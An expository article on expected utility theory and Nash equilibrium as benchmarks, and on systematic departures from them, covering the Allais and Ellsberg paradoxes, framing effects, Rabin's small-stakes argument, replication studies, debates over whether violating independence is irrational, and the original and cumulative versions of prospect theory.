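# Bounded rationality and predictable departures from expected utility in choices and games

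## Expected utility and Nash equilibrium as benchmarks

Expected utility theory is the standard economic account of how a rational person chooses between options with uncertain results. The person assigns a number, called a utility, to each possible result, multiplies it by the chance of that result, adds up the products for each option, and takes the option with the highest total. Nash equilibrium is the corresponding idea for situations where the result also depends on what other people do. Both became central to economics after the Second World War, and from the 1950s onwards experimenters found that people often choose in ways that the two theories rule out. Many of these departures recur in the same direction, which makes them predictable. Psychologists and economists have built several kinds of model to describe them. In prospect theory, for example, people judge gains and losses from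 a reference point. Other models draw on bounded rationality, Herbert Simon's idea that limited information, computing power and time shape choice. Almost all of this work compares people's choices with one of the two benchmarks.

### Gambles and utility

A gamble, or lottery, is an option that pays stated amounts with stated probabilities. An even chance of $100 or nothing is a gamble, and $40 for certain counts as a limiting case. The expected value of a gamble is the sum of its payoffs, each multiplied by its probability. The even chance of $100 or nothing has an expected value of 0.5 × $100 + 0.5 × $0 = $50. In the 17th century, Blaise Pascal and Pierre de Fermat assumed that a gamble is as attractive as receiving its expected value for certain.

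Machina (1990), in *Choice Under Uncertainty*, retells the example that upset this view. In 1728 Nicholas Bernoulli imagined tossing a coin until it lands heads, with a prize of $1 if that happens on the first toss, $2 on the second, $4 on the third, and so on. Each possible toss adds 50 cents to the expected value, and the number of tosses has no limit, so the expected value is infinite. Yet few people would pay more than a moderate sum to play once. Even if the game is capped at a million tosses, its expected value is $500,000, still far more than most people would pay.

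Gabriel Cramer and Nicholas's cousin Daniel Bernoulli each found the same way out: a gain of $2,000 need not be worth twice as much to a person as a gain of $1,000. They replaced the amounts of money with their utilities, which gives the expected utility of a gamble that pays x₁, …, xₙ with probabilities p₁, …, pₙ:

EU = p₁U(x₁) + p₂U(x₂) + … + pₙU(xₙ)

If U is the logarithm of total wealth and the player starts with $50,000, Bernoulli's game is worth about $9.

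Someone who owns nothing and whose utility for money is its square root gets a utility of 10 from $100, so an even chance of $100 or nothing has an expected utility of 5. A sure $40 has a utility of 6.32, so this person takes it, although the gamble pays $10 more on average. The gamble's certainty equivalent, the sure sum that would be exactly as good, is $25, because the square root of 25 is 5. The square root function is concave, meaning that its curve flattens as the amount grows, so each further dollar adds less utility. Anyone with a concave utility function is risk averse and would always rather have a gamble's expected value in cash than the gamble itself. Someone with a convex utility function, whose curve steepens, would rather have the gamble.

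Utility has no natural zero or unit, so doubling every utility number, or adding 3 to each, changes no choice. Only the shape of the curve matters. The theory is testable because one curve must account for all of a person's choices. Someone whose utility is the square root of the dollar amount values an even chance of $100 or nothing at $25, an even chance of $25 or nothing at $6.25, and an even chance of $100 or $25 at $56.25. This person must then value an even chance of $56.25 or $6.25 at $25. An experimenter can ask for the first three values and then check the fourth.

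### The axioms

*Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*, by the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern, gives the standard justification for averaging utilities rather than combining them in some other way. It starts with preferences between gambles rather than utilities, and imposes four conditions on them. Given any two gambles, a person either prefers one or is indifferent (completeness). Someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C (transitivity). If A is better than B and B is better than C, then some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B (continuity). The fourth condition, the independence axiom, is the source of most of the theory's difficulties.

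Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that a person's preferences meet all of these conditions if and only if some utility function exists whose expected value ranks gambles just as the person does. *Von Neumann Morgenstern Utility Theorem*, by Parsert and Kaliszyk, puts the proof into a form that a computer can check. People whose preferences meet the conditions choose as if they were maximising expected utility, whether or not they calculate it.

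To state independence exactly, one needs the notion of a mixture. The mixture αP + (1 − α)R of two gambles P and R gives each prize α times its probability under P plus (1 − α) times its probability under R. It amounts to a ticket that leads to P with probability α and to R otherwise. The axiom then reads:

For all gambles P, Q and R, and every α greater than 0 and at most 1, P is at least as good as Q if and only if αP + (1 − α)R is at least as good as αQ + (1 − α)R.

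Machina explains the appeal of the axiom with a coin that lands heads with probability α. If it lands tails, you get R whatever you chose. If it lands heads, you get whichever of P and Q you chose. So you should make the same choice before the toss as you would have made without the coin. The person with square-root utility does this. Mixing the sure $40 and the even chance of $100 half and half with a certain $0 gives a choice between a 50% chance of $40 and a 25% chance of $100. The expected utilities are now 3.16 and 2.5, half of what they were, so the order is the same. In general, the expected utility of a mixture is α times that of one part plus (1 − α) times that of the other, so R adds the same amount to both sides and drops out of the comparison.

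Independence also has a geometric form, which makes violations easy to see. Each gamble over three fixed prizes, say $0, $40 and $100, is a point in a triangle. The horizontal axis shows p₁, the probability of the worst prize, and the vertical axis shows p₃, the probability of the best. The remaining probability belongs to the middle prize, so the origin is $40 for certain. Moving up or to the left always improves the gamble. An indifference curve joins the gambles that a person finds equally good.

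Suppose two gambles G and H lie on the same indifference curve. Mixing G with itself changes nothing, so by independence G is as good as any mixture of G and H. These mixtures form the straight line between G and H, so the curve is straight. Mixing G and H with a third gamble K, in the same proportion α, moves both points the same fraction of the way towards K. The segment between them shrinks but keeps its direction, and by independence its ends are still equally good. With a suitable K and α, such a shrunken copy can lie anywhere inside the triangle, so all the curves are parallel.

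Algebra gives the same answer. Setting expected utility equal to a constant k and solving for p₃ yields a straight line in p₁ with the slope

[U($40) − U($0)] / [U($100) − U($40)]

in which k does not appear. For the square-root person the slope is 6.32/3.68, or 1.72. Each extra percentage point of risk of getting nothing takes 1.72 extra points of chance at the $100 to make up for it, whereas someone who cared only about expected value would settle for 0.67. Steeper lines mean more risk aversion. Since one slope fixes a person's preferences over the whole triangle, two choices are enough to catch an inconsistency, and the French economist Maurice Allais published just such pairs of choices in 1953.

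Few choices outside casinos and laboratories come with stated probabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Descriptive Decision Theory* (2017) describes how the statistician Leonard Savage extended expected utility to choices without them in 1954. If a person's preferences satisfy a somewhat longer list of axioms, that person behaves as if they had both a utility function and subjective probabilities, which are degrees of confidence in each event. Games need this extension because players are not told how likely each of their opponents' actions is.

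### Games and equilibrium

A game consists of players, the strategies open to each, and a payoff in utility to every player for each combination of strategies. *Epistemic Conditions for Nash Equilibrium* (Aumann and Brandenburger, 1995) uses a simple game with two players, Rowena and Colin. Suppose they want to meet, cannot contact each other, and must each go to either the café or the station. In each cell of the payoff table, Rowena's payoff comes first.

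| | Colin: café | Colin: station |
|---|---|---|
| **Rowena: café** | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **Rowena: station** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

A best response is a strategy that gives a player the highest expected payoff, given the other players' strategies. If Colin goes to the station, Rowena's best response is to go there too, even though both would prefer to meet at the café. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, in which each is a best response to the rest, so no player gains by changing strategy alone. Nash (1950), in *Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games*, called such a set "self-countering". Holt and Roth (2004), in *The Nash equilibrium*, offer a test: if all players announced their strategies at once, nobody would want to reconsider. Meeting at the café and meeting at the station both pass this test.

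The game has a third equilibrium, in which both players use mixed strategies, which assign probabilities to their available actions. If Colin goes to the café with probability q, Rowena expects 2q from the café and 1 − q from the station, and these are equal when q is one third. The game is symmetric, so if each goes to the café with probability one third, neither can do better by changing. Each expects two thirds of a point, less than in either of the other equilibria. Colin's probability depends on Rowena's payoffs rather than his own, because it has to make her indifferent between the café and the station.

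Some games have no equilibrium unless players can use mixed strategies. Nash (1951), in *Non-Cooperative Games*, proved that with mixed strategies every finite game has at least one. The proof defines an adjustment in which each player shifts some probability towards the actions that would give a higher payoff than the current mix. This adjustment is continuous, so by Brouwer's fixed-point theorem it leaves at least one set of strategies unchanged. No action would then give any player a higher payoff than their current strategy, so those strategies form an equilibrium. When a game has several equilibria, the proof does not show which one players will reach. Nash remarked of one small game with three equilibria that people in empirical tests tended towards one in particular.

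Nash equilibrium assumes that each player chooses optimally given his or her beliefs about the others, and that those beliefs are correct. Without correct beliefs, optimal choices may not form an equilibrium. Suppose Rowena and Colin want to meet. Rowena goes to the station because she expects Colin there, while Colin goes to the café because he expects Rowena there. Both choose optimally given their beliefs, but they get nothing. In some games, such as the prisoner's dilemma, the best choice doesn't depend on beliefs about the other player. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect, and defecting gives a player a higher payoff whatever the other does.

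Aumann and Brandenburger showed that players' choices form a Nash equilibrium if every player is rational, knows his or her own payoffs and knows what the others will choose. In their treatment of mixed strategies, players need not randomize. Rowena goes to one place, and the probabilities describe Colin's uncertainty about which. With two players, if both know the payoffs, know that the other is rational and know the other's beliefs, those beliefs form an equilibrium. *Epistemic Game Theory*, a chapter in the *Handbook of Game Theory*, describes equilibrium as "rationality plus correct beliefs" and concludes that strategic reasoning alone cannot produce it. Something else has to make the beliefs correct, such as long experience of the game or a prior agreement, and people playing a game for the first time usually have neither.

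### Random error and systematic departure

Some departures from a benchmark are random errors, equally likely in either direction, while systematic departures go in the same direction across people or occasions. In his Nobel lecture, published by Chicago Booth, the behavioural economist Richard Thaler explains why this difference matters so much to economists. They readily accepted that people make mistakes, because random mistakes cancel out on average and a model can absorb them with an error term, but predictable mistakes do not cancel out.

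If a person truly prefers the safer option in each of two pairs of gambles but slips 20% of the time, they will choose safe then risky in 16% of trials (0.8 × 0.2) and risky then safe in another 16%. If one pattern is far more common than the other, a constant slip rate cannot explain the difference.

Real slips are probably not constant, since people confuse near-equals more readily than options that are far apart. Researchers therefore often replace a fixed preference with a probability of choosing one option over another, as He and Natenzon (2023), in *Moderate Utility*, note. The most common formula is the logit choice rule, also called softmax. For two options A and B,

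P(A) = e^(λU(A)) / (e^(λU(A)) + e^(λU(B)))

where U is the expected utility of each option and λ, the sensitivity parameter, governs how strongly choice responds to differences between them. At λ = 0 the person picks at random, and as λ grows the better option approaches certainty. For the sure $40 (utility 6.32) against the even chance of $100 (utility 5), the person takes the $40 with probability 66% when λ = 0.5 and 93% when λ = 2. These values of λ mean something only relative to the scale of U: if one doubles all the utilities, one must halve λ to get the same predictions. Cerreia-Vioglio, Maccheroni and colleagues (2020), in *Multinomial logit processes and preference discovery*, write the same rule with a noise term that divides utility, and let the noise depend on how long the person has to decide. When every player in a game chooses by such a rule and expects the others to do so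 too, the result is a quantal response equilibrium.

Under the logit rule, noise can also shift choices in one direction. In the diluted pair from before, a 50% chance of $40 against a 25% chance of $100, the gap in expected utility is half as large, so with λ still at 2 the share of safer choices falls from 93% to 79%. The person's utilities have not changed and independence holds exactly, so a shift like this is not enough to show a violation of expected utility. But the rule never gives the better option a probability below one half, so it cannot explain a single person who mostly takes the safer option in one pair and mostly takes the riskier one in the other.

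### Description or standard

Economists have used expected utility and Nash equilibrium both as descriptions of what people do and as standards for what they ought to do. Stefánsson, in *The Economics and Philosophy of Risk*, lists explaining, predicting and prescribing among the uses of expected utility, and Holt and Roth point out that advice to all the players of a game must be an equilibrium, or it is bad advice for at least one of them. A choice that violates either theory is evidence against it as a description, but counts against it as a standard only if one thinks the chooser had good reason. Thaler accordingly teaches his business students to maximise expected utility while relying on prospect theory to predict what people will do.

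## Choices between gambles that break expected utility

### The Allais pairs

Allais's 1953 examples were thought experiments with enormous stakes. In one question, you choose between 100 million francs for certain and a gamble that pays 500 million with probability 10%, 100 million with probability 89% and nothing with probability 1%. In the other, you choose between an 11% chance of 100 million and a 10% chance of 500 million. Many people choose the certain 100 million in the first question and the 10% chance of 500 million in the second, but no utility function permits both choices under expected utility theory.

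Taking the certain 100 million means that, with amounts in millions,

U(100) > 0.10U(500) + 0.89U(100) + 0.01U(0)

and subtracting 0.89U(100) from both sides leaves

0.11U(100) > 0.10U(500) + 0.01U(0).

Taking the 10% chance of 500 million over the 11% chance of 100 million means that

0.10U(500) + 0.90U(0) > 0.11U(100) + 0.89U(0)

and subtracting 0.89U(0) gives

0.10U(500) + 0.01U(0) > 0.11U(100),

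which contradicts the earlier result. The questions differ only in an 89% chance that both options share, of 100 million in one question and of nothing in the other. Economists therefore call the pattern the common-consequence effect, or simply the Allais paradox.

*Prospect Theory* (Kahneman and Tversky, 1979) used smaller sums, in hypothetical questions put to students and university staff in Israel, where the median family then earned about 3,000 pounds a month. Of 72 people, 82% preferred a certain 2,400 pounds to a gamble paying 2,500 with probability 33%, 2,400 with probability 66% and nothing with probability 1%. Kahneman and Tversky then removed a 66% chance of 2,400 from both options, and 83% chose the remaining 33% chance of 2,500 over a 34% chance of 2,400. If U(0) is zero, the majority choice in the first question implies that 0.34U(2,400) is greater than 0.33U(2,500), and the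 majority choice in the second implies that it is smaller. Some 61% of the respondents made both choices.

Kahneman and Tversky also adapted a simpler kind of example from Allais for 95 people. Offered 3,000 for certain or an 80% chance of 4,000, 80% took the 3,000. Offered a 25% chance of 3,000 or a 20% chance of 4,000, 65% chose the chance of 4,000. Choosing the certain 3,000 implies that U(3,000)/U(4,000) is above 0.8. Choosing the 20% chance of 4,000 implies that 0.20U(4,000) is greater than 0.25U(3,000), so the same ratio is below 0.8. The second pair of options is the first with every probability of winning divided by four, which is the same as mixing each option with a 75% chance of nothing. By the independence axiom, that can't change which option is better. The switch in preference is called the common-ratio effect.

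Kahneman and Tversky's explanation was that people give extra weight to outcomes that are certain, which they called the certainty effect. Cutting the chance of winning from 100% to 25% reduces a gamble's appeal more than cutting it from 80% to 20%, although both are cuts by three quarters. In a choice between holidays, 78% preferred a certain one-week tour of England to a 50% chance of a three-week tour of England, France and Italy, but when the chances were 10% and 5%, 67% chose the longer tour. Preferences can also reverse when neither option is certain. Of 66 people, 86% preferred a 90% chance of 3,000 to a 45% chance of 6,000, but 73% preferred a 0.1% chance of 6,000 to a 0.2% chance of 3,000.

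### Losses, stages and descriptions

Kahneman and Tversky then turned the gains into losses. The table shows the share of people who chose the larger but less likely amount.

| Options | As gains | As losses |
|---|---|---|
| 4,000 at 80%, or 3,000 for certain | 20% | 92% |
| 4,000 at 20%, or 3,000 at 25% | 65% | 42% |
| 6,000 at 45%, or 3,000 at 90% | 14% | 92% |
| 6,000 at 0.1%, or 3,000 at 0.2% | 73% | 30% |

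In each row the majority choice reverses between gains and losses, which Kahneman and Tversky called the reflection effect. It rules out defending the common-ratio choices as a simple preference for a high average and low spread. A certain loss of 3,000 has a better average than an 80% chance of losing 4,000, and no spread, yet 92% chose the gamble.

In another of their experiments, people imagined a two-stage game. The first stage had a 75% chance of ending the game with nothing and a 25% chance of leading to the second, where they could have either 3,000 for certain or an 80% chance of 4,000. They had to choose before the game began, so overall they were choosing between a 25% chance of 3,000 and a 20% chance of 4,000. When people saw those odds directly, 65% had chosen the 4,000, but in the staged game 78% of 141 people chose the 3,000. Apparently they ignored the first stage because both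 options shared it, which Kahneman and Tversky called the isolation effect.

Choices also depend on whether outcomes are described as gains or losses. One group imagined receiving 1,000 pounds and then choosing between a further 500 for certain and an even chance of a further 1,000. Another group imagined receiving 2,000 and then choosing between a certain loss of 500 and an even chance of losing 1,000. Both groups faced the same choice between ending up with 1,500 for certain and an even chance of 1,000 or 2,000. In the first group, 84% took the certain option, while 69% of the second group gambled. A utility function of final wealth can't produce this difference. Kahneman and Tversky concluded that people value changes in wealth rather than its level, and built prospect theory on that idea.

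The best-known demonstration of framing, Tversky and Kahneman's term for such effects, dates from 1981 and involves lives rather than money. They asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease expected to kill 600 people. One group could either save 200 people for certain or take a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody, and 72% chose to save the 200. Another group chose between 400 deaths for certain and a one-third chance that nobody would die, with a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. These options were equivalent to the first group's, but 78% took the gamble. Researchers call this the Asian disease problem, after the fictional epidemic in its wording.

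### Prices and unknown odds

The psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic found in 1971 that people's preferences between bets can reverse depending on how they are asked. They paired bets that were worth almost the same on average. In a typical pair, one bet gave a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1, while the other gave a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. People often chose the likely $4 but put a higher price on the chance of $16. In one experiment, 73% of 173 participants did this in every pair in which they had chosen the safer bet. Someone who prefers a bet should not put a lower price on it, so these preference reversals challenge the assumption that a person has a single ranking to reveal, which is more basic than independence. The economists David Grether and Charles Plott tried in 1979 to show that poor incentives or confusion had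 caused the effect, but it persisted under their controls.

All the gambles so far had stated probabilities. In 1961 Daniel Ellsberg imagined an urn holding 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. If you could win $100 by betting on either red or black, you would probably choose red. If you could bet on either "red or yellow" or "black or yellow", you would probably choose "black or yellow", which covers exactly 60 balls. But the first choice implies that you think red is more likely than black, and the second implies the opposite. No subjective probabilities fit both choices, so Savage's extension of expected utility fails as well. Ellsberg only asked people informally, but later experiments confirmed that many people avoid bets with unknown odds.

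### Risk aversion at small stakes

Concave utility is the standard account of why people buy insurance. Kahneman and Tversky asked 95 Stanford students to imagine a policy that was barely worth its premium, and then offered them a cheaper version. The buyer pays half the premium. If damage occurs, there is an even chance that the buyer pays the other half and the insurer covers the whole loss, or that the insurer refunds the payment and the buyer bears the loss. Some 80% declined, although anyone with a concave utility function should accept. To see why, set the utility of suffering the loss at 0 and of present wealth at 1, and let p be the probability of damage. Full insurance is barely worth buying, so its utility equals that of going uninsured, 1 − p. By concavity, paying only half the premium has a utility of at least 1 − p/2. The cheaper policy therefore has a utility of at least (p/2)(1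 − p) + (1 − p)(1 − p/2) = 1 − p, and more if utility is strictly concave.

The economist Matthew Rabin gave a more damaging argument in 2000. Many people would refuse an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $110. Rabin proved that anyone who maximises expected utility of wealth and would refuse this bet at every level of wealth must also refuse an even chance of losing $1,000 or gaining any sum, however large.

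The argument requires only that the utility curve be concave. Refusing the bet means that the next $110 would add less utility than the last $100 did. If the person would still refuse when $110 richer, the following $110 must add less than the top $100 of the previous $110, which accounts for at most ten elevenths of that $110's utility. Each further $110 therefore adds at most ten elevenths as much utility as the one before, and all possible gains together add less than 11 times the utility lost with the first $100. In the other direction, each $100 lost takes away at least as much utility as the one before, and from the third loss onwards the amount rises by at least a tenth of the utility lost two steps earlier. Ten such losses together take away more than 14 times as much utility as the first, so no prize, however large, can compensate for an even chance of losing $1,000.

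Even someone who refuses the small bet only at wealth levels below $300,000 must, when worth $290,000, refuse an even chance of losing $2,000 or gaining $12 million. Other economists replied that the theorem concerns only utility of total wealth, and that one can keep the independence axiom while applying utility to the income from each gamble. They are right, but applying utility to income gives up the idea that a rational person judges a gamble by the total wealth it could leave them with.

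### How far the patterns hold

Ruggeri et al. (2020), in *Replicating patterns of prospect theory for decision under risk*, asked 4,098 people in 19 countries and 13 languages 17 of Kahneman and Tversky's questions, with the sums adjusted to local incomes. In the pooled data, 94% of the questions replicated, as did 12 of 13 comparisons between pairs of questions. Most effects were smaller than in 1979. In the choice between a 20% chance of 4,000 and a 25% chance of 3,000, for example, 65% chose the 4,000 in the original study and 51% in the replication. The certainty, isolation and framing comparisons held in every country, while the reflection effect was the weakest. Expected utility could account for about 44% of the pairs of choices. The money was again hypothetical, so the replication shows that the original answers were not peculiar to the Israeli sample, but it does not show that people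 would choose the same way for real money.

Whether the Allais paradox appears depends on the stakes and the design of the experiment. Blavatskyy, Ortmann and Panchenko (2022), in *On the Experimental Robustness of the Allais Paradox*, re-analysed 81 experiments on the common-consequence effect and called it "a fragile empirical finding". The effect appeared in 38 experiments, was absent in 27 and ran the other way in 16. It is more likely when the prizes are large and hypothetical, and when the middle prize is close to the top one, such as 2,400 and 2,500. It is less common when experimenters describe the gambles in stages or as frequencies. It tends to reverse when the riskier option moves probability equally from the middle prize to the best and worst prizes. In Allais's version, the riskier option moved ten percentage points to the best prize and one to the worst. Blavatskyy and colleagues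 also note a laboratory experiment with small prizes in which only 10 of 153 students violated expected utility in either direction.

In *How common is the common-ratio effect?*, Blavatskyy, Panchenko and Ortmann (2022) found the common-ratio effect in 85 of 143 experimental designs, no effect in 43 and the reverse effect in 15. The common-ratio effect was strongest where experimenters had scaled the probabilities down furthest. When the payoffs were real money, it was less common at higher stakes.

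Some of these shifts could be noise, since people are more likely to make mistakes when the options' expected utilities are close. To avoid this problem, McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing Common Ratio Preferences from Common Ratio Effects Using Paired Valuation Tasks*, asked 900 people to state amounts that would make the options equally good, and found no systematic common-ratio preference. Echenique and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Robust Testing of the Allais Paradox by Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations*, reply that stated amounts can also mislead unless people are exactly risk neutral. They prefer to test whether the majority choice switches, because under the logit rule noise alone should not change which option a person chooses more often. By this stricter test, 41% of the 143 designs show the effect and 7% show its reverse.

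A group's majority choice can switch even if everyone in it has expected-utility preferences. Suppose 60% of people slightly prefer the safer option and 40% strongly prefer the riskier one. Scaling down the probabilities can leave the 60% choosing almost at random while the others keep choosing the riskier option, so the majority switches.

When Echenique and Tserenjigmid applied their test to the choices that McGranaghan and colleagues had collected, the effect and its reverse each appeared in 10% of cases. Those experiments used probabilities and prizes far beyond the classic ones. In *Connecting Common Ratio and Common Consequence Preferences*, McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues (2026) tested this wider range with 2,102 people and 20 combinations of probabilities. One combination started with a choice between a certain $27 and a 90% chance of $35. Both Allais effects appeared near the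 classic values. Across much of the rest, the common-ratio effect was modest and the common-consequence effect clearly reversed. People also tended to prefer a mix of the certain sum and the gamble to either alone, which independence also rules out. Expected utility therefore fails in more than one direction, and Allais's examples come from a small part of the range where it fails in the direction he described.

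### Whether breaking independence is irrational

Defenders of the axiom argue that somebody who breaks it can lose money for nothing. Suppose Ann prefers a certain 3,000 to an 80% chance of 4,000, and a 20% chance of 4,000 to a 25% chance of 3,000. She owns a ticket that pays 3,000 if she draws a spade from a full pack. For a small fee, a trader offers to replace the 3,000 with an 80% chance of 4,000. That makes a 20% chance of 4,000 overall, so Ann pays. If she draws a spade, the trader offers her 3,000 for certain in place of the 80% chance, for another small fee, and she pays again. Whatever she draws, she ends up with what her own ticket would have given her, less the fees. This money pump works only if five things are true:

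1. Ann will pay some small fee to swap an option for one she strictly prefers.
2. She cares only about the probabilities of the final prizes, so a gamble in two stages is as good to her as the same gamble in one.
3. After drawing a spade, she chooses as she would if she had never risked drawing another suit.
4. She takes each offer as it comes, without looking ahead.
5. Paying to end up where you could have stayed for free is irrational.

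Real people often don't meet the condition about stages. In Kahneman and Tversky's staged game most took the 3,000, so many of them would turn down the trader's opening offer. Ann could also foresee that she will buy back the 3,000, and so refuse to start. But the trader can instead give her a ticket that lets her choose between the 3,000 and the 80% chance if a spade is drawn. Ann expects to choose the 3,000, so she will pay to swap this ticket for a plain 20% chance of 4,000, which she could have had for free by choosing the 80% chance after the spade.

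The argument works only if Ann must choose afresh after the draw. If she can make a plan and keep to it, she takes the 80% chance as planned and pays nobody. The condition that she must ignore the risks she has already run is very close to the independence axiom, so the argument is unlikely to persuade anyone who doubts the axiom because they think those risks matter.

Savage had been caught out by Allais's questions himself. He first chose as most people do, and then, in his 1954 book, rewrote the options as a lottery with 100 numbered tickets. With Allais's prizes, in millions of francs, it looks like this:

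| Option | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million for certain | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| The gamble against it | 0 | 500 | 100 |
| 11% chance of 100 million | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| 10% chance of 500 million | 0 | 500 | 0 |

Tickets 12 to 100 pay the same under both options in each question, so Savage thought they should not affect the decision. The other tickets offer the same choice in both questions. He changed his answer to the question without a certain prize and said he had corrected an error.

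Allais thought the choices in his examples could be reasonable, because a person may care about the whole spread of outcomes and not only about a sum that values each outcome separately. On this view, how much one outcome matters can depend on the others. A 1% risk of nothing matters a great deal when the alternative is a guaranteed fortune, and very little when you will probably get nothing anyway. Savage's table deliberately leaves out this dependence by comparing the options ticket by ticket.

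Buchak (2017), in *Replies to Commentators*, defends a theory that expresses Allais's idea as a formula. The value of a gamble is the utility of its worst outcome plus each possible improvement in utility multiplied by r(p), where p is the probability of getting at least that much and the function r expresses your attitude to risk. This equals expected utility when r(p) = p, but when r(p) = p², improvements that are less than certain count for less than they do under expected utility.

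Squaring the probability of getting at least a given amount can account for the common choices in both of Allais's questions. If nothing, $1 million and $5 million have utilities of 0, 1 and 2, a certain $1 million has a value of 1. This is slightly more than the 0.99² + 0.1² = 0.9901 of a gamble with a 99% chance of at least $1 million, including a 10% chance of $5 million. A 10% chance of $5 million has a value of 2 × 0.1² = 0.02, more than the 0.11² = 0.0121 of an 11% chance of $1 million. Prospect theory also weights probabilities, but to describe what people do, whereas Buchak holds that such weighting can be rational.

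The philosophers Johanna Thoma and Jonathan Weisberg object that money is itself a gamble, since a million dollars might buy a happy life or a house with lead in the soil. If they spread out the utility of each sum to allow for this, Buchak's theory no longer recommends the Allais choices unless the spread is implausibly small. Buchak answers that utility probably rises less steeply than in her example, and that a million mostly removes the worst possibilities, which makes the spread lopsided. With both changes, her theory recommends the Allais choices again, though she admits that these assumptions are speculative. She also answers that people in a thought experiment treat the million as simply good. On that reading, the Allais choices are still evidence for a principle, but the principle may recommend different choices when the money is real.

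James Joyce, another philosopher, argues that such preferences can waste money. He imagines Jacob, whose utility is the dollar amount and whose r(p) is p². One bookmaker offers to sell Jacob, for 10 cents, a bet that pays $1 with probability 30%. Another offers him 50 cents to take the opposite side. Jacob values the bet at 9 cents and would want 51 cents to take the opposite side, so if he judges each offer alone, he refuses both. Accepting both would have left him with 40 cents for certain, because the bets cancel out. Buchak replies that Jacob should judge the bets together, and accept both if he knows that both offers are coming. If he doesn't know, she says, missing the 40 cents is bad luck rather than irrationality. The same response was open to Ann, and it has the same drawback, because what a bet is worth to Jacob then depends on what else he holds or expects.

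Buchak also appeals to what people think on reflection. In a 1968 experiment, Kenneth MacCrimmon gave people the Allais problem and then asked them to judge written arguments for each side. About 40% made the Allais choices, but 80% found the argument for them more logical. In a repeat with a more qualitative presentation, 50% did. Buchak points out that people tend to stand by these choices after hearing the case against them, whereas they give up intransitive ones. Joyce thinks people make the Allais choices because they overvalue losses and let the wording of a question decide what counts as a loss, and both agree that this would be a mistake. Buchak cites a small study of choices about health outcomes, but it cannot settle which explanation is right, because of seven people who explained their Allais-like choices, two gave reasons like hers, two gave reasons like Joyce's and three mixed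 them.

More recent attempts to separate mistakes from genuine preferences have not settled the dispute either. *When Are Decisions Improvable?* (Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues, 2026) compared three methods of identifying mistakes: looking for specific misconceptions, asking people how confident they are, and checking whether the same pattern appears in a related task that has a right answer. Each method identified different risky choices as mistakes.

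## Prospect theory as a model of those choices

Prospect theory replaces the utility function in the expected-utility formula with a value function, which applies to gains and losses rather than to wealth, and it replaces probabilities with decision weights. Kahneman and Tversky proposed the theory in 1979 and revised it in 1992. Most economists who apply it today use the revised version.

### The 1979 version

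Kahneman and Tversky divided a choice into two phases. In the editing phase, people simplify the options. Most importantly, they code each outcome as a gain or a loss from a reference point, which is usually what they already have. They may also merge identical outcomes, so that two 25% chances of 200 become a 50% chance of 200. They may separate out a sure gain, so that an 80% chance of 300 with a 20% chance of 200 becomes a certain 200 plus an 80% chance of another 100. They also drop whatever the options have in common, which is why most people ignored the first stage of the two-stage game. No equation governs these steps, and doing them in a different order can produce different options to compare.

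In the valuation phase, the person puts a number on each edited option and takes the highest. A gamble that pays x with probability p, y with probability q and otherwise nothing has the value

V = π(p)v(x) + π(q)v(y)

where v is the value function, with v(0) = 0, and π is the weighting function, with π(0) = 0 and π(1) = 1. If the gamble is certain to pay at least y, the person treats y as already won and weights only the chance of the extra amount, so V = v(y) + π(p)[v(x) − v(y)].

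The value function is concave for gains and convex for losses, because a change matters less the further it is from the reference point. The step from 100 to 200 feels larger than the step from 1,100 to 1,200, whether the amounts are gains or losses. The function is steeper for losses than for gains, a property called loss aversion. The weighting function overweights small probabilities and underweights moderate and high ones. Decision weights differ from beliefs, so a person can know that a chance is 1% and still weight it as if it were 5%.

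The 1979 weighting can give a higher value to a plainly worse gamble. Suppose that a 10% chance has a weight of 0.186 and a 5% chance a weight of 0.132, and that v($100) is 57.5 and v($99) is 57.0. A 10% chance of $100 is then worth 0.186 × 57.5 = 10.7. A 5% chance of $100 combined with a 5% chance of $99 is worse, but its value is 0.132 × 57.5 + 0.132 × 57.0 = 15.1, because the weights of two 5% chances add up to more than the weight of one 10% chance. In economists' terms, the first gamble dominates the second, and few economists accept a theory in which people choose dominated options. To avoid this problem, Kahneman and Tversky assumed that people notice and discard such options while editing. Bernheim and Sprenger (2019) point out in *Direct Tests of Cumulative Prospect Theory* that most economists have found this repair unsatisfactory and rarely use it.

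### The cumulative version

The repair that lasted came from the economist John Quiggin, who suggested in 1982 that people weight the chance of doing at least a certain amount well, not the chance of each separate outcome. Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, applied the idea to gains and losses separately and called the result cumulative prospect theory. The value of a gamble is the sum of v(x) over its outcomes, each multiplied by a decision weight:

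- weight of a gain x = w⁺(chance of winning x or more) − w⁺(chance of winning more than x)
- weight of a loss x = w⁻(chance of losing x or more) − w⁻(chance of losing more than x)

Tversky and Kahneman illustrate this with a gamble in which you roll a die and win that many dollars if the number is even, or lose that many if it is odd. The $6 prize gets the weight w⁺(1/6), the $4 prize gets w⁺(1/3) − w⁺(1/6), and the $2 prize gets w⁺(1/2) − w⁺(1/3). The losses get their weights in the same way, starting from the $5 loss.

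In the split gamble, the 5% chance of $100 still has a weight of 0.132, but the 5% chance of $99 now gets only the rest of the weight for a 10% chance, which is 0.186 − 0.132, or about 0.055. The split gamble is worth 10.69 and the original 10.72, so the model now ranks the better gamble higher. Tversky and Kahneman acknowledged that the cumulative version can't explain why people sometimes choose dominated options when the dominance is hard to see.

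Prospect theory covers bets without stated probabilities, because a person can attach weights directly to events. Tversky and Kahneman gave 156 money managers an Allais problem about the next day's change in the Dow Jones index. They could have $25,000 for certain, or a bet that paid $75,000 if the index rose by more than 35 points, $25,000 if it rose by less than 30 or fell, and nothing in between. Of the managers, 68% took the certain sum. When neither option paid anything for a change below 30 points, 77% chose the one that could pay $75,000. The two choices together violate the independence axiom, and 53% of the managers made both.

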